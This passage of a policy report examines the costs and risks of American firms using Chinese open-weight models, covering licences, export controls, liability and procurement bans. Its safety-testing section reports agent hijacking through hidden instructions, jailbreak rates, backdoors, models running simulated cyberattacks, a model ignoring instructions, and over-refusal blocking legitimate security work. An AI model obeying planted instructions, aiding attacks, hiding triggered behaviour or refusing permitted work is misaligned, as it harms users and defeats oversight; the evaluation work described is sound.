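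| July 2026 | Businesses that pay for AI (Ramp) | 6.1% used a platform that serves many models, up from 4.5% in January |
| 22 August 2026 | Tokens on Vercel (Constellation Research) | Open models from all countries had 62%, up from 28.4% on 24 June |

The figures of 6 percent of businesses and 62 percent of tokens are consistent, since a few heavy users account for much of the traffic. The median business on a model-serving platform spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that buys AI. Of the businesses on these platforms, 96.4 percent also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending rose 21 percent in a month, so Kharazian thinks they are using cheap models to do more with AI rather than to cut back.

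Ramp's measure could be too high, because the platforms also serve American models and the 2025 spending includes chips that companies rented for other purposes. It could also be too low, because Ramp can't identify what its customers spend on AI chips at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a company that runs Qwen on its own chips doesn't pay a host.

Many companies also prefer not to discuss their use of Chinese models. Semafor's *The secret ingredients powering AI chatbots* calls the use of open models at large American companies opaque. It cites a survey in which 9 percent of Americans trusted Chinese models and 52 percent trusted American ones, so a company whose chatbot runs on Qwen has little reason to advertise it.

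Download counts are a poor measure of business use, because a host can download a file once and serve thousands of customers, while an automated test may download the same file every night. Each country's share also depends on which models are counted. In a study by MIT and Hugging Face, new Chinese models had 17 percent of downloads and new American ones had 15.8 percent, according to VC Cafe's *Why Open Source AI From China Is Eating Silicon Valley’s Lunch* (2025). The Decoder (2026) cites a December 2025 report in which Chinese models had more than 44 percent, but only among popular new models.

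Worldwide totals are also weak evidence about American companies. According to ABC News, the market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that people downloaded the Kimi app more than 930,000 times worldwide in the week after K3's release, but only about 86,000 times in the United States. There is a similar divide in scientific papers. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) looked at papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models. Chinese open models featured in 37.1 percent of those with authors at Chinese institutions and 9.2 percent of those with no visible link to China.

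### The 80 percent figure

People often say that 80 percent of American startups use Chinese models. The claim goes back to August 2025, when The Economist quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He said there was an "80% chance" that entrepreneurs pitching to the firm were using a Chinese open-source model. The article seemed to apply the figure to everyone who pitched, and VC Cafe repeated it that way in November.

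Casado later explained that he had meant 80 percent of the startups that run open-source models, and that only 20 to 30 percent of the startups pitching to his firm run them, according to CIW News' *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains*. That works out at 16 to 24 percent of all the startups pitching to the firm.

The corrected figure is still one investor's estimate, and it covers only companies that sought money from one firm in mid-2025. A startup may also use a Chinese model for a minor task and Claude for everything else. The true share was probably higher by late 2026, because every dated measure of use has risen since mid-2025.

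### Licences that charge the host

The weights of Kimi K3 are free to download, but Moonshot's licence restricts who may sell access to the model. A company that sells access to models must sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in combined revenue over any twelve months. Interconnected, a technology blog, calculates that almost every company that hosts models is above that limit. A company that runs K3 only for its own staff pays nothing.

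Moonshot wants up to 30 percent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3, according to Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage in August, and Alibaba was seeking similar deals for its newest model. On the day Moonshot published the weights, Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, most of them at the same price as Moonshot. A fee might explain the matching prices, but so might the cost of running such a large model.

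Startups would probably end up paying such a fee. If a host needs $1 per million tokens to cover its computing costs and must give up 30 percent of its revenue, it has to charge $1.43. Every host of K3 would face the same fee, so none could undercut the others by avoiding it.

Anthropic would benefit. In the earlier example with identical buyers, where hosts charged $1, the closed developer had to absorb the whole $0.50 cost of a rule. If hosts charged $1.43, it could pass on $0.43 of that cost, but only if buyers had no equally good model without a fee.

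Other Chinese developers have also tightened their terms. BestHub reports that MiniMax requires written permission for any commercial use of M2.7, including modified versions, and that Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3.6-Plus without publishing its weights. A startup that chose Chinese models because they were free has to read the licence of each new version.

### Why the laboratories might stop publishing

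Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted little interest, so the company published the weights of later models, according to Interconnected. Open weights made Moonshot known abroad and let other companies' servers handle demand that its own could not. Both reasons for publishing weights weaken as a lab becomes well known and can afford more chips.

The laboratories also need money. DeepSeek took in about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026 and lost about $106 million, according to the report Nolan cites. Lindy uses an American host, so DeepSeek probably earns nothing from Lindy, and DeepSeek's investors are paying for part of Lindy's saving. They may not do so indefinitely. DeepSeek was preparing for a possible stock market listing in Shanghai in 2027, and Moonshot was planning one in Hong Kong.

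Chinese companies were still publishing leading open models in November 2026, when the top four on Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* came from Moonshot, Tencent, DeepSeek and Z.ai. If one of them stopped publishing, startups could switch to another, but the Chinese government could restrict all four at once. American developers are a less reliable alternative. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes their open releases as one-off events that nobody can plan around.

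### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. The draft would ban exporting core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state-run newspaper Global Times. It would also ban exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

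The draft exempts technology that developers have already released as open source and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Lindy could therefore keep using DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is already public.

A developer would probably need a licence before posting a new model that contains a restricted technology, because the model is not public until it is posted. GLM-5.3 is good at finding software flaws, and its successor may be better, so Z.ai could need permission to publish the successor. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. The list of restricted technologies is still a draft, but developers have had to register some transfers in advance since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*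 (2026).

The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad but not selling access to it through an API. A laboratory could therefore avoid the licensing process by keeping its weights in China and selling access from there. American hosts could not run the model, and companies that insist on keeping their data in the United States would have to use an older open model or go back to a closed one.

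Lindy would keep the model it has, but Škvorc writes that its pricing "only works if inference keeps getting cheaper". If no new open models appeared for a year, a free model that had been six months behind the frontier would be about eighteen months behind. The startup in the example could keep paying $400,000 for it, or return to Claude and pay $4 million at the old prices. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek, saving millions* reports that Crivello has said he would go back to Claude if Anthropic cut its prices. Without new free models to compete with, Anthropic would have less reason to cut prices.

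## Safety work and risk passed to hosts, deployers and the public

When Lindy moved its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, it stopped paying for Anthropic's safety work as well as its computing power. That safety work includes testing models before release, filtering dangerous requests, employing staff to look for abuse, and making corrections when something goes wrong. A company that uses a free model has to do this work itself, find a host that does it, or go without.

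### What comes with a closed model

A company can run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, buy access from an American host such as Together, or buy access directly from Z.ai. The table shows who does the safety work in each case.

| Included with a closed model | Model run in-house | Model bought from an American host | Model bought from its developer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Whatever the developer chose to do; the company does the rest | The same, plus any tests the host runs | The developer |
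| Filters against misuse | The company, if it adds them | The host, if it offers them | The developer |
| Monitoring for abuse | The company, for its own users | The host, for its own customers, if it looks | The developer, which can see customers' text |
| Corrections | The company installs and rechecks each new version | The host | The developer |
| Defence against copyright claims | Usually nobody | Depends on the host's contract | Depends on a contract that is hard to enforce from abroad |
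| Control over every copy | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |

The developer of a closed model tests it once for all its customers. In the earlier example, testing and documenting one model cost $1.5 million. If 1,000 companies ran the same free model and each spent $20,000 checking it, they would spend $20 million in total, much of it repeating the same tests. Most would probably spend far less and accept more risk.

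Z.ai can filter requests to its own service, but The Next Web points out that those filters don't apply when someone runs the weights on other hardware. American hosts may add their own filters, though no frontier rule requires them to. A company with a public chatbot might need a filter against weapons questions, but a law firm whose own staff use GLM-5.2 to summarise contracts has little need for one.

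Monitoring works better for a company that sees a lot of traffic. Anthropic can notice a hacker who spreads one attack over fifty accounts. If the hacker instead used an open-weight model through ten different hosts, each host would see only a few harmless-looking requests, and if the hacker ran the model at home, nobody would monitor it.

Corrections also take longer with downloaded models, because each company has to learn that Z.ai has published a better version, install it and check that its product still works.

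A downloaded model file can itself be dangerous. The security company F5 advises companies to confirm where a model came from, keep to a fixed version, scan every file and test the model on an isolated machine first. It also warns against untrusted files in the Pickle format, which can run hidden code when opened. Companies that buy access to a model leave these checks to the host.

### How Chinese models did in government tests

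CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has examined several Chinese models. It usually downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers, so its results show roughly how the models behave for a company that does the same.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of these measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, website or piece of code that an AI agent will read while carrying out a task. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware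 and gave away users' passwords.

That ratio gives no absolute rate, but no rate can exceed 100 percent, so attackers can't have hijacked the American models in much more than 8 percent of attempts on average. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports similar rates for phishing, malware and other restricted uses, at 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models.

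Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department had a message to promote, but CAISI reported much better results for a Chinese model ten months later, which suggests it wasn't simply looking for bad news.

That model was GLM-5.2. CAISI placed it in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and hid attacks in them. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on each model and kept the one that worked best for each combination of target and hiding place. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software that writes new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The second test is weaker evidence than the first because it covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

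GLM-5.2 still refused most openly malicious hacking questions when CAISI added the best of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaking also tended to make its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, got a worse result. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking tests on it. The two sets of hacking results are compatible because GLM-5.2 seems to refuse questions that state a criminal purpose, but it never refused CAISI's exploit-building tasks, which did not state one.

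The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published its weights. Their joint report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking and gives no hijacking or jailbreak rates. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

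The institutes switched off some of the American models' safeguards for that comparison to measure what the models could do. A criminal who buys ordinary access to a closed model would face those safeguards, so the difference in useful help may be smaller than the difference in steps.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the newer GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a problem for honest deployers too.

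### What a deployer can and cannot repair

A deployer can do a lot about hijacking because it decides what the agent can do. It can stop an agent that reads outside email from sending email, or have a person approve each payment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's agent receives 100 emails with hidden instructions each year. The closed model follows 0.5 percent of them and the free one 6 percent, matching DeepSeek's ratio of 12. If each hijacking costs $5,000 to clean up, the yearly cost is $2,500 with the closed model and $30,000 with the free one. The 100-person company in the earlier example saved about $11,400 a year by switching, so it would lose money overall. If a person approved outgoing messages and this prevented damage from nine in ten hijackings, the free model's cleanup cost would drop to $3,000, plus the approver's time.

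A deployer can also add a filter, retrain the model to refuse certain requests, or choose a more secure model. The choice of model matters a great deal, since GLM-5.2 resisted public hijacking attacks that often work on other open models, and F5's July 2026 security scores varied widely among Chinese models.

But a deployer can't repair a fault it doesn't know about, such as a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary requests without seeing the behaviour. CAISI's mandate, as NIST describes it, includes looking for backdoors in foreign systems. Closed models could contain backdoors too, but their developers know how they trained them and can investigate, while a deployer of an open-weight model usually has only the finished weights.

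A deployer's safety work protects only its own copy of a model. Even if Lindy spent millions making its copy of DeepSeek safe, a criminal could still download the original.

### How a weak rule on deployers can make AI less safe

Since regulators can't easily reach Z.ai, they might set a minimum level of safety for the deployer instead. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how such a rule can make the final product less safe.

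The game has a developer that makes a general model and a deployer that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both of them. The two then agree how to share the revenue. The developer decides how much safety to build into the model, and the deployer decides how much to add. If either walks away, both earn nothing.

In the paper's example, safety is measured in points and the two share revenue equally. Each point of final safety brings in $1 million, because customers pay more for a safer product. The cost of adding safety rises with the square of the number of points added, so 10 points cost $1 million and 20 cost $4 million.

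Without a rule, each side adds 25 points, because a 26th would cost slightly more than the $0.5 million that side would earn from it. The product reaches 50 points and brings in $50 million. Each side receives $25 million, spends $6.25 million and keeps $18.75 million.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer's product to reach 49 points. The developer can do nothing and let the deployer add all 49. This costs the deployer $24.01 million, slightly less than its $24.5 million share of the revenue, so the deployer complies rather than leave the market. The developer loses $0.5 million in revenue but saves $6.25 million on safety work. The product ends up with 49 points instead of 50.

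Without the rule, the developer would not have tried this, because the deployer would still have added only 25 points and the product would have earned half as much. The floor guarantees that the deployer will make up for whatever the developer leaves out.

| Rule, with revenue shared equally | Points added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
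| None | 25 | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| Floor of 49 on the deployer | 0 | 49 | $24.5 million | $0.49 million |
| Floor of 60 on the deployer | 5 | 60 | $29.7 million | $0 |
| Floor of 30 on the developer | 30 | 55 | $18.5 million | $21.25 million |
| Floors of 50 on the developer and 100 on the deployer | 50 | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

In this example, any floor on the deployer between 37.5 and 50 points lowers safety, and a floor of 38 lowers it the most, to 38. A stricter floor raises safety, but the deployer pays for nearly all of the increase. American frontier rules most resemble the row with a floor on the developer alone, where safety rises slightly and the deployer gains from the developer's required work.

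With minimum safety requirements on both sides, safety doubles and each side earns more than it did without a rule. Promises alone to invest more in safety wouldn't be credible, because the deployer moves last and would do better to break its promise.

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum safety requirement on the deployer lowers safety whenever the developer and deployer both get part of the revenue. They also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which the two choose performance as well as safety, and weak requirements aimed mainly at the deployer again lowered safety. These results depend on customers noticing safety and paying for it. If they don't, neither the developer nor the deployer has much reason to add any without a rule.

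The result is different when the model is free. Z.ai receives nothing when a deployer runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so in the game it adds no safety and has none to withdraw. The deployer keeps all the revenue and, even without a rule, spends $25 million to add 50 points of safety. A floor of 49 therefore has no effect, and a floor of 60 raises safety to 60. The rule can't lower safety, but the deployer bears its whole cost.

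The product is as safe as before only because the example assumes that both sides add safety at the same cost. If a developer could add it for half as much, the shared game would reach 75 points, while the free model would stay at 50. Developers probably have that advantage for general safeguards, since one developer's work serves thousands of deployers.

In practice, developers of free models do some safety work. Z.ai sells access to its own models and has a reputation to protect, which may be why it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights. Licence fees would make safety floors on hosts backfire again. If Moonshot received 30 percent of a host's revenue from Kimi K3, a floor on the host between 42.5 and 50 points would lower safety. The remedy in the last row of the table, floors on both the host and the developer, requires a regulator who can enforce a rule against the developer.

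### When deployers pay for the developer's safety work

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that safety floors don't backfire in a game where one provider serves several competing companies. The provider chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each company. The companies decide how much safety training to add, then compete for customers. Only the companies face fines or a damaged reputation when the model misbehaves, but the provider still has a reason to make the model safer because it can charge more for it.

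Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier paper's simplified costs and its lack of competition and detailed bargaining. The order of moves probably matters too. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the developer's share is settled before it chooses how much to invest, so it can cut safety work without reducing its share. In Tsoy's game, the fee is set after the provider invests, so a provider that cut its safety work would have less to sell. A strict safety minimum for the companies can even lead the provider to do more safety work, because its training saves them money they would otherwise have to spend to comply.

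The provider may still do too little safety work. Suppose a $1 million training project would save 100 companies $30,000 each, or $3 million in all. If the provider can recover half of the savings through higher fees, it earns $1.5 million and goes ahead. If it can recover only 30 percent, it earns $0.9 million and doesn't, although the companies would willingly have split the full cost. In that case, a rule requiring the project would leave the provider $0.1 million worse off and the companies $2.1 million better off.

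Tsoy also considers a provider that is legally liable for accidents. If a regulator moves part of the companies' existing liability to the provider, fees rise to match, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. This is the same result as with the payroll tax. New liability, by contrast, raises safety spending if training can prevent the accidents, but may reduce it if most of them are unavoidable, because the whole business becomes less profitable.

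When a free model appears, each company has a better alternative and can negotiate a lower fee with its closed provider. The provider does as much safety work as before but earns less, so it absorbs more of the cost. Safety falls only for companies that switch, because they lose the benefit of the provider's training and have to pay for all of their own. Moving liability to the free model's developer doesn't help them, because they pay no fee that could be adjusted and have little prospect of collecting from the developer.

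The analysis leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the main target of SB 53 and similar laws. It also assumes that the company using the model bears the losses from accidents. That fits a travel agency, which loses customers when its chatbot gives bad advice, but a host might lose nothing when a customer uses a hosted model to attack a hospital.

### Who pays after an accident

The deployer is the first to pay for ordinary mistakes, whichever model it uses. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about a discount. If the insurer in Manhattan used GLM-5.2 to advise policyholders and a wrong answer cost one of them $50,000, that person would seek compensation from the insurer.

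With a closed model, the insurer could ask the developer to share the loss, but it would probably recover little. Large American developers generally promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output. This indemnity usually doesn't cover bad advice, and contracts normally limit what the developer owes for anything else. A deployer that uses a free model therefore gives up less legal protection than it might expect. Losing the copyright indemnity does matter to a publisher or an advertising agency, whose main worry is a copyright claim.

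A typical open licence offers even less. DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which supplies software "as is", with no warranty and no liability for its authors. A host may offer its own guarantee, but it would take on the risk of a model it didn't train and would presumably charge for that.

Deployers do benefit from taking this risk. The startup that cut its yearly bill from $4 million to $400,000 could set aside $500,000 for accidents and still be $3.1 million better off. Its customers share in the saving only if competition forces it to lower its prices, and people outside the transaction get none of it.

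### How companies respond to the risk

Many organisations distinguish between the Chinese service and the downloaded weights. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred DeepSeek's app from government devices. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that Microsoft employees could not use the app because the company was concerned about propaganda and where the data went. At the time, Microsoft was selling access to DeepSeek R1 on its own cloud, after running its own tests.

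A ban on the app keeps a company's data out of China but does nothing about hijacking, because the same weights are just as easy to hijack on a server in Virginia. A ban on all Chinese models is even cruder. A purchasing department that only asks a supplier whether its model is Chinese would treat GLM-5.2 like DeepSeek R1, although CAISI's tests suggest they differ greatly. It would be more useful to ask which version the supplier runs, who hosts it, what the agent can do without approval, and who pays if something goes wrong. The supplier has to spend time answering these questions even if it never has an accident.

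Insurers have also started to protect themselves. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI from general liability cover. The clauses apply to both open and closed models. A deployer whose insurer adopts them has to buy separate cover or carry the risk. An insurer offering separate cover would probably want to see test results, which a closed developer can supply but the user of a downloaded model may have to pay for.

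### What users lose when a regulated model is late or refuses

Users also bear costs that developers don't record as compliance spending. If a new model were worth $5 a month more than the old one to each of 20 million subscribers, a 30-day review before release would cost them $100 million in lost benefit. The developer in the earlier example lost $148 million from the same delay, so counting only the developer's loss would miss about two-fifths of the total.

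Free models reduce this loss for people who can use them instead, but they are little help to someone waiting for an ability that only the newest closed model has, or to an employee whose company bans Chinese models.

Refusals most affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. A security consultant testing a hospital's network with the hospital's permission asks for much of the same help as a criminal hacker. If Claude refuses as often as it did in SaferAI's tests, she has to do the work by hand, use GLM-5.2, or persuade Anthropic to give her special access.

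### Harm to people who never chose the model

The attacks on Firefox described earlier could harm people who have never used an AI model. A victim could sue the attacker if he were identified, but would have as little hope of collecting from Z.ai as New York's attorney general would. The victim's lawyer would also have to prove that the attack depended on GLM-5.3 and not on some other tool.

Victims of attacks that use a closed model also have difficulty winning damages, but there are other ways to get the fault fixed. A state can demand an incident report from Anthropic, customers and journalists can embarrass it, and it can close the attacker's account the same day. The same pressure on Z.ai could improve only its next model, because it can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

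A closed developer can also give defenders a head start. Fasano and colleagues describe how Anthropic first released its Mythos model only to trusted security teams, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3's weights, by contrast, reached defenders and criminals on the same day. Simple techniques that often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude in Anthropic's own tests.

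Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was already making automated attacks cheaper in June, and that it costs about half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. Small criminal groups gain most from this, so their victims may include firms and households that were previously not worth attacking.

Only part of this harm is a cost of the gap in the rules. Suppose criminals using a free model cause $100 million of damage in a year, and the testing and safeguards required of closed developers would have prevented $30 million of it if they had applied to that model. The gap costs $30 million, because the other $70 million of damage would have happened even under the rules. If the safeguards would have cost the free model's developer $5 million, the gap saves the developer $5 million at a cost of $30 million to the public.

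No compliance budget includes these losses, which are spread across ransom payments, repair bills, insurance premiums and the wages of security staff who have to install fixes faster. A government that added up only what OpenAI and Anthropic spend on audits would find a narrow rule cheaper than a broad one, even if the narrow rule cost society more.

The $30 million is much harder to estimate than an audit fee. Criminals can strip the safeguards from published weights, so duties on the developer might prevent very little damage unless they led it to withhold the model. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3 to secure their systems. If a small software company that could not afford a comparable paid model uses a free one to find and fix flaws in its software, the damage this prevents offsets some of the damage criminals do.

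## Measures to close the gap and who pays for each

A government can narrow the gap between regulated and unregulated models by lightening the duties on its own developers, or by extending those duties to foreign models by regulating someone within its jurisdiction, such as an American host. It can also pay for an alternative to the foreign models or negotiate with Beijing. Each measure moves some of the cost to a different party.

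### Exempting open models at home

Europe's carbon market has long given free permits to cement makers, steelworks and other industries with foreign competitors. Governments bear the cost, because they could have sold those permits. A steelworks with free permits still has a reason to pollute less, since it can sell the permits it doesn't use.

The closest equivalent in AI is an exemption for open models, which the White House framework grants in full and the EU's AI Act grants in part. It lets Nvidia or Meta publish weights on much the same terms as Z.ai. But an exempt developer has nothing to sell if it does extra testing, so the exemption removes the incentive to test along with the duty. The exemption costs the treasury nothing. The cost falls on whoever suffers harm that testing would have prevented, and closed developers still pay to meet their own duties.

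An exemption might also persuade a closed developer to publish its weights. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) models when this would happen. In its game, one company develops a general model, another adapts it, and the two share the revenue. A regulator sets a threshold on a scale from closed to fully open. A developer whose model falls below it pays a penalty, which can represent the cost of the duties that open models escape.

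Opening the model costs the developer its share of sales, plus the work of documenting and releasing the model safely. In return it gains reputation and no longer pays to run the model for customers. It stays closed if:

penalty < openness required × (sales given up + cost of release − value of reputation − hosting cost saved)

The amounts in brackets are for a fully open model. If the adapted model brings in $100 million, a closed developer keeps $50 million and spends $5 million on hosting, so it earns $45 million before any penalty. If it opened the model fully, it would give up the $50 million and spend $80 million on the release, but it would gain reputation worth $15 million and save the $5 million on hosting. That would leave it $110 million worse off. Opening the model a fifth of the way would cost it $22 million, and opening it halfway would cost $55 million.

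| Openness required | Penalty | Profit if closed | Profit if just open enough | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $10 million | $35 million | $23 million | Stays closed and pays |
| 20% | $30 million | $15 million | $23 million | Opens up to the line |
| 50% | $30 million | $15 million | −$10 million | Stays closed and pays |
| 50% | $60 million | −$15 million | −$10 million | Withdraws the model |

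The two rows with a $30 million penalty show that a stricter definition of openness can lead to less openness. When the threshold is 50 percent, the developer pays the penalty and the model stays as closed as before.

Qiu and colleagues assume that the cost of release rises with the model's quality, which is why the $80 million is so large. Uploading files costs almost nothing, so the assumption makes sense only if releasing a strong model safely takes a lot of work. The assumption leads to their main result, that developers of strong models tend to treat the penalty as a business expense and keep their models closed. With a weak model, a well-chosen penalty can leave both companies better off, because the second company can improve an open model more cheaply.

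A duty on publishing has the opposite effect. In the second row, a developer is $8 million better off opening its model than keeping it closed, so it would close the model again if testing or liability for open models cost it more than $8 million.

The game has no foreign competitor, and adding one makes withdrawal more likely. If a free Chinese model cut the closed developer's share of sales from $50 million to $20 million, the developer would earn $15 million before the penalty. It would lose $1 million if it met the 20 percent line and $15 million if it paid the $30 million penalty, so the rule that had led it to open the model would now drive it out of the market.

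At the costs estimated earlier, exemptions for open-weight models would not persuade a leading laboratory to publish its weights. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would save about $20 million a year in compliance costs but lose a large part of its sales. The strongest models don't qualify for the EU's exemption. An exemption therefore mostly helps companies that would have published their weights anyway.

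### Taking DeepSeek out of government systems

Governments can restrict foreign models most easily in their own purchasing. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security published an order telling civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they have. The order covers 102 agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). According to AGORA's summary, an earlier law barred DeepSeek's application from intelligence agencies' national security systems, with exceptions for research.

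The department acted under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a council of federal officials reviews a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

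The DHS order extends well beyond DeepSeek's own app. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it as covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A federal agency could not buy Lindy's assistant while it runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, even though an American host runs the model. Most of the risks the order lists concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects personal data and keeps it on servers in China. Only the warning that the models may contain malware or other weaknesses applies to weights on an American server.

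Agencies can ask for an exception within 60 days of the order's issue if they have a "compelling justification". The order is dated 24 July but appeared in the Federal Register only on 20 October, so the 60 days may have run out before the public could read it. The notice does not explain how to count the 60 days.

Suppliers will probably bear most of the cost. Agencies may have little to remove, since ChinaTechNews notes that no public record shows any of the 102 agencies using DeepSeek. But the ban also applies to prime contractors and subcontractors, according to *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026), and each has to find out whether anything it sells contains a DeepSeek model. After an earlier order under the same law, against the software company Acronis, the National Law Review advised contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into what they sell and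 use, and noted that the rules did not make clear what counted as prohibited use. If 10,000 contractors each spent 20 hours on such an inquiry, at the consultants' rate of $148 an hour used earlier, the total cost would be $29.6 million, even if none found a DeepSeek model.

Those inquiries are hard to do well, because a supplier's supplier may have adapted a DeepSeek model and renamed it. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party use a major tracking challenge. A contractor can also comply by switching to another Chinese model, since the order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. Bills in Georgia and Kansas in early 2025 would also have covered other Chinese models on state devices, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025).

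The order does not restrict private businesses or individuals (IANS, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). The insurer in Manhattan can keep using DeepSeek unless it also sells to the government.

Purchasing rules can also widen the gap. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The Pentagon had not threatened Chinese laboratories with anything similar. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) argued that the government was penalising an American company for its safety standards and creating an opening for cheaper, unregulated models.

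### A general ban and the letters against it

After Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, Washington considered restricting Chinese models for everyone. Axios reports that the Commerce Department had weighed supply-chain restrictions and the Entity List, which requires a licence for dealings with a listed company. The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office had considered a milder step, an official advisory discouraging companies from using the models.

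The Entity List would probably achieve little on its own. It mainly controls what Americans send to a listed company, and a person who downloads published weights sends the company nothing. Z.ai was already on the list under its old name, Zhipu, when CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and American hosts began selling it.

Two open letters opposed broad restrictions that month. One was sent to President Trump on 22 July by the Little Tech Association, a new group of nearly 200 startups and their backers. Its signatories, who included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, warned that a ban would kill hundreds of startups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, and asked for targeted safeguards instead (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*).

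Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other large companies published the second letter two days later. In it, they defended open-weight models in general and warned against "premature restrictions" that would "stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (quoted in Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). They also feared that restrictions would drive more users to Chinese systems, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026). That concern is a strong argument against restricting American open models but a weak one against banning Chinese ones.

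The signatories had money at stake. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, notes that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. They included chipmakers, server vendors and cloud operators, which earn more when other companies run free models, and software firms that buy AI. Their prediction may still be right, and the price ceiling described earlier supports part of it.

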